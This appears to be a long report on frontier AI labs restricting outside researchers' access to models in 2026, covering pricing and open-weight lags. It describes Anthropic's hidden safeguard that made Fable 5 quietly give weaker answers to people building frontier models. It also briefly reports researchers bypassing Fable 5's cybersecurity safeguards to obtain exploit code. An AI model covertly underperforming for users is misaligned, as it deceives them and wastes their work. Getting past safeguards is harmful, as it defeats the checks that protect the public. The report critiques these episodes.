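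Governments can delay a release regardless of what the company wants. Leicht expects security agencies to get new models first, then trusted defenders, then vetted firms, with everyone else getting limited access some months after development. The US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and has since written a framework for giving "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that in August neither the list of partners nor the threshold that determines which models are covered was public. Smaller laboratories worry that such rules will favour the companies already at the frontier.

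Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to expect laboratories to keep releasing strong models, but a weaker reason to expect them to release their best ones promptly.

### Whether the gap feeds itself

According to the fourth premise, whoever has the best models uses them to build better ones sooner. Outsiders fall further behind, in relative terms, only if progress accelerates or their lag gets longer. If capability keeps doubling every four months and the lag stays at three months, laboratory staff's models will remain 1.7 times as capable as those available to outsiders.

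This makes METR's assessment of Anthropic the most relevant evidence so far. If a doubling in the speed of progress carries over to the capability that matters for research, it would raise the factor for a three-month lag from 1.7 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, which is what the premise predicts. According to Tadepalli, however, much of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments. If so, the feedback would depend largely on chips, and access to the models alone would not let outsiders keep up.

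Competition among the leading companies is some evidence against the strong claim that a few months of sole access to the best model is enough for a company to move far ahead of the others. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview before announcing it in April, and in June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Leicht wrote in May that OpenAI already had a cybersecurity model of reportedly similar ability. By the end of October, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. If the claim were true, Anthropic would probably have been well ahead by then.

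But the index covers only the models that companies have announced. OpenAI and Google also have strong internal models and enormous compute, so they don't need Anthropic's models to keep up. Their success is weak evidence of how a university group or start-up would fare if it had to do its research with whatever these companies sell.

A better test would give an unreleased model to randomly chosen outside research groups and compare their progress with that of groups without it. Glasswing wasn't such a test, because Anthropic chose the partners for their importance and they used the model for security work. The partners found thousands of flaws in weeks, which suggests that outsiders can quickly make use of a stronger model. However, Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. An AI research group with a much better coding agent might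 similarly end up with more experiments than it could interpret or afford to run.

The second premise is well supported. Laboratory staff do have better models than outsiders, although for much of 2026 the difference was probably modest for ordinary research. The fourth premise is much more speculative, and depends on progress accelerating faster than laboratories can shorten their lags.

### Interfaces for research

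One proposal is structured access, which lets researchers use or examine a model under controlled conditions without giving them the weights. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) considers what access different research projects need and proposes that developers provide research interfaces. These could let a vetted researcher fine-tune a closed model or look at its internal activity.

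Structured access would help most with studying models. Someone who only wants to write experiments faster would gain more from ordinary access to this year's model than from deeper access to last year's. Structured access can still reduce the gap in research tools if it includes unreleased models, but that would raise the same objections about security and competition as any early release.

Laboratories also worry that fine-tuning interfaces could leak their methods or help people remove safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong post was moderately optimistic about this. The commenter argued that as laboratories grow, they will want to rely less on trusting every employee, so they will have to build internal interfaces that remain safe even if an adversary gets an employee's level of access. Letting a few outside groups use those interfaces would then take relatively little extra effort,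 and the commenter suggested that it wouldn't add much risk if the outsiders numbered, say, a fifth as many as the employees. Even if this is feasible, laboratories may see no benefit in doing it.

### Trusted access programmes

A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public can't use. Glasswing was one of the first such programmes for a frontier model. In October 2026, Anthropic merged it into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and offers security professionals Anthropic's most capable models with fewer requests blocked. Google runs a similar scheme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

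Fairwind's rules show what laboratories consider sufficient protection. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Fairwind has over 650 partners and that applicants have to pass a background check. Only an organisation's internal security teams may use the model. They have to log in with phishing-resistant authentication, Google requires logs of their use, and they can't pass their access on.

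A university could meet most of those conditions, so a laboratory could run the same kind of programme for AI research. One participant in the LessWrong discussion knew of cybersecurity programmes at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but of no equivalent for reducing safeguards on AI research. The reasons are probably competition and urgency, rather than any greater difficulty in vetting researchers. A hospital that fixes its software with Mythos doesn't compete with Anthropic, while an AI group might use it to develop a better training method. Defenders also need the model before attackers get something similar, whereas a two-month delay in a study of neural networks rarely harms anyone.

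Academic groups and safety organisations pose less of a commercial threat than start-ups, so the programmes could probably reach them first. Anthropic's June plans for Glasswing mentioned safety testers among the groups it wanted to add. But the company would still choose the groups, and a research group that depends on its goodwill might hesitate to criticise it. Publishing the criteria and letting an independent body choose the groups would reduce that problem.

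### Evaluator access

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving model evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluator who can test only the public version might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

Access varies by company and model. METR got GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but a comment in the LessWrong discussion says that Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, did not have access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

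The Code's provision also covers only evaluation. A team allowed to test an unreleased model for a few weeks can't necessarily use it to write its own software, although doing so would probably speed up its evaluations. Access also doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation, a problem that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses. Extending the provision to research use would demand much more of companies, because evaluators are few and can sign strict agreements, while there are many thousands of AI researchers.

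### Public money

Governments could pay for researchers to use models, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed for the US national research resource in 2022. This would address cost and usage limits, and it would help a university with no budget for coding agents more than any of the early-access schemes would.

Companies already give away a lot of access. OpenAI announced free use of its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, which it says will spread the benefits of AI in research. But OpenAI could end the offer, and it did not include the internal model that produced the October manuscripts. Public funding would be more dependable, but a grant can pay for a model only if the company is willing to sell it.

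Governments can negotiate better terms than ordinary customers can. Google Cloud reports that all 17 US National Labs will get accelerated access to Google DeepMind's research tools, beginning with AI co-scientist, a system that helps develop hypotheses. Universities might get similar terms if a national agency negotiated for all of them at once. For countries outside the United States, Leicht suggests offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. This would give the country some leverage, because a company that broke the agreement would lose the energy supply for an expensive data centre. Only governments could make a deal of this size, however, and Leicht accepts that the US government might still try to restrict access.

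### A rule against private head starts

These proposals give selected outsiders access to models that laboratories would otherwise keep to themselves, or cover the cost of using models already on sale. A more radical approach would stop laboratories from benefiting from the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested legislation requiring laboratories to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before its developer could use it to build a successor.

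Patel mainly wants to make alignment problems easier to find and fix, but the rule would also directly weaken the fourth premise. Outsiders could use a new model for AI research three months before its developer could use it to build the next one. A laboratory's staff would still have more compute and better knowledge of their own methods, but the model would no longer give them a head start. Amodei's version would slow the feedback without giving outsiders anything, since a laboratory could keep the model secret throughout the waiting period.

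Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in April between releasing Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in every major operating system, and not using it to develop the next one. Anthropic might have waited, which some people would consider a benefit of the rule, but a company in a close race would be tempted to release too early. An exception for dangerous models would help, but it would give laboratories a reason to describe their best models as dangerous.

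The rule would also be hard to enforce. A company could release a version whose strict safeguards made it useless for AI research, wait 90 days, and then let its staff use the unrestricted version. Regulators would have to decide whether that counts as public release, and whether fixing a bug in the training code counts as building a successor. They would also need to know what staff were doing with a new model during the waiting period.

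## Access restricted by a company and by a government, June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers outside the laboratories had access to it for three days. On the first day, they learned that Anthropic had set the model to give weaker answers to people building frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. A US government directive then took the model offline for nearly three weeks.

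### The hidden limit

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, screened each request for content about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's apps told the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic calls this rerouting a fallback.

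Under the safeguard on AI development, by contrast, Fable 5 would still answer requests, but less well, and the user would not see that the safeguard had been applied. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the 319-page system card. It gave three examples of the work covered: building pretraining pipelines, which feed a model large amounts of text in the first stage of its training; building distributed training infrastructure, which lets many chips train one model together; and designing the chips themselves. Anthropic could alter the request before it reached the model, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or add a small set of extra weights that changed the model's behaviour.

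Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the same document, it said it introduced the limit because it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it thought a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

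A hidden limit can waste more of a researcher's time than an open refusal. Suppose a start-up asks a model for code to spread a training run over 500 chips, and the code it receives leaves a third of them idle. The engineers might blame the network, the chips or their own settings, and spend a week looking for the fault. If the model had refused, they would have known within seconds to try a different one.

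The limit also resembled one of the risks assessed in Anthropic's system card, that a misaligned Claude could undermine research inside other well-resourced AI developers. Anthropic had deliberately done a milder version of this by making Claude underperform for some of those developers. A customer who noticed would have had no way to tell whether the cause was Anthropic's limit or a misaligned model. The company had evidently seen some connection, because the original card had a footnote about the hidden safeguards in the section on that risk.

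### The reversal

The backlash began within hours and came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from advocates of open models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

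Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. API customers would also get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, two days after the launch.

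Anthropic explained the secrecy mostly as a way to release the safeguard sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that the switch to a visible safeguard might produce more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Some researchers whom the hidden version would have left alone could therefore lose Fable's help, though they would know about it.

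Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Silicon Canals similarly points out that a visible block solves the transparency problem but leaves open whether the block should exist. Lambert wrote that the quick correction did not fully restore trust.

### What a small share of traffic can hide

Three requests in every 10,000 sounds negligible. Anthropic's two estimates together suggest that it would not have been negligible for the organisations concerned.

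Suppose that all the affected traffic comes from 0.1% of organisations, and that each of them uses Claude $k$ times as much as the average customer. They then produce $0.1\% \times k$ of all traffic, and the share of their own requests that the limit affects is

$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\% \times k} = \frac{30\%}{k}$$

If they are average customers, the limit affects 30% of their requests. Companies that train large models are probably heavy users, so a $k$ of 10 may be more realistic, which would lower the share to 3%. Either share could be higher, because Anthropic's figure was "fewer than" 0.1%.

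Counting organisations can mislead in the same way. If Anthropic had 300,000 business customers, 0.1% of them would be 300. There may well be fewer groups than that training large language models from scratch, so a limit could affect every one of them and still affect fewer than 0.1% of Anthropic's customers. Lambert makes a version of this argument in the Interconnects article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepting that only a small percentage of users would notice but arguing that those users matter because they spread AI, and an understanding of it, beyond a few companies.

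None of this shows that the harm was large. Suppose a group needs 20 weeks to build a model with Fable's help, including four for training infrastructure, and the fallback model makes those four weeks take 40% longer. The project then takes 21.6 weeks, a delay of 8%. The delay would be worse for a group that works only on training infrastructure, and close to zero for one that studies small models and needs none. The share of traffic doesn't show these differences between groups.

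Anthropic's estimate also applied only to the hidden version. The revised card replaces the percentage with a vaguer statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

### Which researchers ran into the safeguards

Independent evaluators had some of the best-documented trouble with the new safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers screened every test prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Claude Code, which some evaluators used, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so to tell which model had done what, evaluators had to search the logs and sort the tasks themselves. Most evaluators used the API, where a flagged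 prompt produced a refusal unless they turned on a fallback.

These choices can change a score noticeably. Suppose the classifiers flag 20 of a test's 200 tasks, Fable 5 solves 80% of the rest, and Opus 4.8 would solve 60% of the flagged ones. The score is 72% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, 78% if Opus answers the flagged tasks, and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. An evaluator could reasonably report any of the three, but readers would need to know which it was before comparing Fable 5 with another company's model.

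Apart from those about evaluation, most of the documented complaints were about biology and cybersecurity. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. Other users filed bug reports, including one about a refusal to edit a security architect's CV. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" caused a downgrade on 10 June, although Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

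In June, an AI researcher was probably more likely to lose Fable's help to the filters on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation than to the one on AI development. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback for those four subjects, so up to 5% did. The filter on AI development affected 0.03% of traffic. Sessions and traffic are different units, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The AI control researchers on LessWrong also had trouble with the cybersecurity safeguards.

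On launch day, Lambert wrote of being unable to trust the best model in the world for professional work on building models, but did not complain of a specific refusal. The article also says the episode had made other people building open models more motivated.

### The government directive

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

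The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need internal checks on the nationality of people who use AI. Such checks would be especially awkward for universities, because many graduate students in American AI groups are foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, two students on the same project could have had access to different models. The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which is unusual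 because access restrictions normally exempt a laboratory's staff.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the exploit code.

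If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did nothing to keep these particular abilities from foreigners, who could get them from a Chinese model. The government may have had the broader worry that a gap in the safeguards that exposes only trivial flaws today could be a sign of other gaps. Those safeguards were on a model that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous to release two months earlier. That argument is hard to judge because the government did not set it out in the letter, and most of what is publicly known about the report comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look minor.

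Anthropic complied but objected. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but argued that this directive did not qualify. It also argued that perfect resistance to such bypasses was not yet possible, so applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. The second argument seems strong to the extent that the only evidence was a narrow bypass, but any company with imperfect safeguards could use it against any suspension.

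### GPT-5.6 Sol and the return of Fable 5

OpenAI's newest model was also not generally available that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The headline of *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, covered both this limited release and the return of Fable 5. METR had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so some outsiders had access, but a university group that lost Fable 5 could not simply switch to OpenAI's latest model.

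Anthropic received a directive under export control law and published an account of it the same day, whereas OpenAI apparently received a request. A request is easier for a government to adjust as it learns more, but it leaves less of a public record, and outside researchers have even less chance of finding out when the restriction will end.

Access to Anthropic's models came back in stages:

| Date | Change | Who could use the model |
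|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The directive arrives | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Those organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | No change for the public until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide |

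The public could use Fable 5 for about three of its first 22 days. Vetted American organisations regained the more powerful configuration before anyone else regained the restricted one, roughly the order Leicht had predicted for access in general. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Such approval had become a condition of selling this model, although no general law required it.

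Fable 5 was slightly worse for programmers when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. AI researchers use Fable for coding more than for almost anything else, so the cybersecurity fix made it slightly less useful to them. Ordinary subscriptions also included Fable only until 7 July, for up to half of a user's weekly limit. After that, subscribers had to buy credits to use it.

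For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic also promised government partners earlier access before release, technical staff to help with their tests, and a significant allocation of compute. Such testing may prevent another sudden suspension, but it could also lengthen the wait for everyone else if the tests take a long time or turn up problems.

The earlier conversion from benchmark scores gives a rough range for how much work research groups lost to the suspension. If having Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8 raised a group's output by 11%, like one of the smaller upgrades, the group lost about two days' work over the 19 days. If the gain was 41%, like the jump to Mythos Preview, it lost five or six days' work, and most groups would survive even that.

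However, this was an unusually mild test of dependence because researchers had used Fable 5 for only three days. Few could have built a project around it, and most probably went back to the models they had used before. A suspension after six months of use would be more disruptive, particularly for a group halfway through an experiment that used the model to grade answers. Nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days, so a cautious group would also have had to plan for one lasting six months.

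### Contract bans and the cut-offs of 2025

Before Fable 5, companies restricted rivals' use of their models mainly through contracts and by closing accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's terms include broad bans on building competing models, and the limits of these bans are often unclear. A university that trains a small open model for a paper may technically be building a competitor, though a provider would gain little from enforcing the ban against it. A start-up with investors and a similar model has more reason to worry about enforcement.

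A contract also works best against people who intend to honour it. A company with careful lawyers may keep its engineers from using Claude to work on its own models, while a less scrupulous company uses it secretly. This was Anthropic's argument for adding a technical limit. Unlike the contract, the classifier assesses each request without information about what the user plans to build. It can therefore allow a rival's request for spreadsheet help and block a student's question about distributed training for a class.

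Anthropic had cut off specific customers three times in 2025. In June of that year, it withdrew most of the direct access to Claude held by Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, with less than a week's notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access without any change to Windsurf's product.

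In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said it did so because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms. It said it would still let OpenAI use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

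The third restriction, in September 2025, covered companies more than half owned by firms based in China or another country where Anthropic does not sell its services. It applied wherever the company operated, so a subsidiary in Singapore lost access along with its Chinese parent. Anthropic cited security risks, including the possibility that these companies would distill Claude to advance their own AI development.

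OpenAI could do without Claude fairly easily because it had its own coding models. Losing Claude was a bigger problem for Windsurf, whose customers expected to find it in the product. A customer without its own model is therefore more exposed than a large rival, even when the rival is the provider's real concern.

### The safety case and the charge of protecting a lead

The core of the safety argument for Fable 5's block is reasonable. If strong models speed up AI development, selling them to other developers speeds up their work too. Some of those developers may have weaker safeguards, and faster progress overall leaves less time to make the systems safe. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to withhold a small amount of the most sensitive help, even from well-meaning customers.

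Anthropic lets its own researchers use its top model for frontier research but denies the same help to others. Jeremy Howard, of the non-profit research group fast.ai, called this "the opposite of the safe path" because the frontier still advances and power becomes more concentrated. Anthropic could reply that a lead gives a careful company time to work on safety and some influence over what others do. But this argument requires outsiders to trust that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and believing it serves the leading company's interests.

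The block's design also fits the safety argument imperfectly. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, but the classifier works the same way whatever safeguards a developer has, so it would also refuse a laboratory with stricter safety rules than Anthropic's.

Anthropic's wording is some evidence of a commercial motive. The system card's section on welfare concerns about the hidden version refers to the limits as "competitive use safeguards" in its heading. A table in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. That definition does not mention risk, whereas the table defines the cybersecurity and biology categories by the harm a request could enable. The wording is not conclusive, because a technical writer may simply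 have picked the most convenient description.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, worried that the hidden policy would strengthen the claim that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Interconnects described the release as reasonable safety policies mixed with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Its main evidence was that Anthropic had built visible classifiers for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI research. Anthropic built one for AI research within days, which addressed that inconsistency but not Howard's point.

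*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, suggests that Anthropic's motives were partly competitive and partly about safety. It considers both legitimate and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. This seems the most plausible reading. Both motives would lead to almost the same policy, so it is hard to tell from the policy which mattered more.

The block hardly affects the developers most able to build dangerous systems soon, because Google and OpenAI have models about as strong as Fable and can use them internally without permission. It probably matters more to Chinese developers and to start-ups, which have weaker models of their own. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic, when it clarified the scope, presented the restriction as a way to keep foreign adversaries from accelerating their frontier training. If that is the main aim, the existing ban on Chinese-owned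 companies already covers many of the intended targets, at least those that obey it, and the classifier is meant to catch the rest. In that case, the block also affects American start-ups and academics, though most of them are not its targets.

A rule designed mainly for safety could give vetted outsiders access, as Anthropic's programmes for security professionals and life scientists do. Anthropic's help pages on fallbacks list no equivalent programme for AI development, even for universities and safety organisations, which makes the accusation that the company is protecting its lead more credible.

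### Where the block stands now

The block on AI development still exists in its visible form, though some later articles wrongly describe the hidden version as current. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the block applies to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 has no such block but the newer Opus 5.5 does.

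| Model | Block on frontier AI development | What happens to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Hidden | Fable 5 gives a weaker answer without notice |
| Fable 5, after the change in June | Visible | Opus 4.8 answers at first; Opus 5 now does |
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 | Visible | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 | None | Not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible | Opus 5 answers |

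The examples of blocked work have changed a little. The current list for Fable includes distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic does not name these chips, but they may include Chinese ones, given its remarks about foreign adversaries. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still block them.

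The block hinders researchers much less than it did in June, because the fallback model has improved. Anthropic rates Opus 5 slightly above the model underlying Fable 5 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a Fable 5 user whose request goes to Opus 5 may lose nothing. A Fable 5.1 user loses roughly a tenth of the research labour the model provides, by the conversion used earlier. The index measures general ability, so it may understate the difference on long infrastructure projects. Fable 5.2 is presumably further ahead of Opus 5.

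This also makes the block look rather ineffective, whatever its purpose. Developers who want help with distributed training can get it, with Anthropic's permission, from an Anthropic model nearly as good as Fable 5.1. The block would matter more if Anthropic kept improving its best models and left Opus 5 as the strongest model without it. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by extending the block to Opus 5.5, so it now affects two of the company's product lines instead of one.

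The remaining problems are mostly practical. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A coding agent could therefore trigger a fallback by opening an old distributed training script while fixing something else. In the apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The API has no fallback unless the developer has set one up, so an automated experiment can stop receiving answers.

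Anthropic also bills customers for these refusals, even when the block comes before the model has produced any output, and bills them separately for the fallback model's answer. It does so to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and because it measures few false positives in this category. Its documentation acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category, so a few researchers will pay for a refusal they should not have received. The charge for one request is likely to be small, but an agent that reads a large codebase sends a lot of text with each request.

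## Whether cheap and open models spread the gains

A researcher who can't get the strongest model can use a cheaper, older or open-weight one. The third premise was that these substitutes fall well short, and model access concentrates research in a few companies only if that is true. There are good reasons to doubt it. Prices for a fixed level of ability are falling fast, open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, and in several studies AI helped novices and outsiders more than people who were already doing well.

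### The price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI project that tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

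Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later. So a group that can't afford a new ability in September might get it for a third of the price in December.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the price of a given score fell about 12-fold a year across all models but less than 5-fold among open-weight ones. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, but the difference suggests that closed providers were also cutting their margins under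 pressure from competitors. In that case, part of the decline could stop if competition weakened.

One reader of the Epoch AI summary pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may not be paying the full cost. Another expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer, because it also includes failed attempts and a person's time. The second objection matters more for research, which is mostly open-ended work that somebody has to check.

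A lower price also doesn't remove a provider's control. GPT-5.6 Luna is an OpenAI product, so a researcher who switches to it from a more expensive model saves money but still needs OpenAI's permission to use it. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) treats falling prices as a reason to worry less about competition from open models. He argues that closed developers are also rapidly cutting the price of each level of performance, which makes open models less appealing.

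### Why the newest models still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because newer models use much more computation to get better results. In the paper's example, computation becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the best result costs 10 times as much.

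A research group can lose access to the frontier even as falling prices let it do far more research. Suppose a group has $1,300 for an experiment, just enough to run it with today's best model. If the price of that model's performance falls 13-fold in a year, the group can then run the same experiment 13 times. But if the cost of using the best model triples over that year, the experiment costs $3,900 with next year's best model, which the group can't afford.

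Agents make the budget matter more, because a researcher can always run another one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes one million each working day, it costs about $600 a month with Kimi and $1,200 with Opus, before any discounts for text it rereads. Many research groups could afford that. A hundred agents would cost $60,000 or $120,000 a month, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory but which hardly any university group could pay.

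Falling prices don't change this ratio. If tokens become 13 times cheaper for everyone, a laboratory with 100 times a university group's budget can still run 100 times as many agents. The laboratory may also benefit more from the price cut, because it has the compute to test the extra agents' ideas.

Cheap models let a student do research that required a well-funded team a year or two ago, but they do much less to bring that student closer to the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about inequality. Many consumers can use the best models today, but access may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets if the cost of the best performance keeps rising.

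### How far behind open-weight models are

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) as the first open model to approach the frontier. Since then, people have mostly measured open models' distance from the frontier as a time lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score.

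Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had matched Claude Fable 5 and was 177 days behind.

The lag at release therefore slightly understates how far behind users of open models are. If open developers release a new model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, their users are six months behind just before the next release and four months behind on average.

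Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging daily measurements of the lag. It found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It then applied a lenient rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag was six months.

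Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Under the strict rule, it had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. The Kimi and Gemini scores are each uncertain by several points, so the lenient rule might well count Kimi as level with Gemini too.

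Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One could therefore describe the same data as a lag of four, six or eight months.

The gap in points is probably a more useful measure for research. By the conversion used earlier, an 8-point gap means the best closed model provided about twice as much research labour as the best open one. A group using the open model would produce about 29% less with the same compute, and a theorist who needs almost no compute would produce nearly 50% less.

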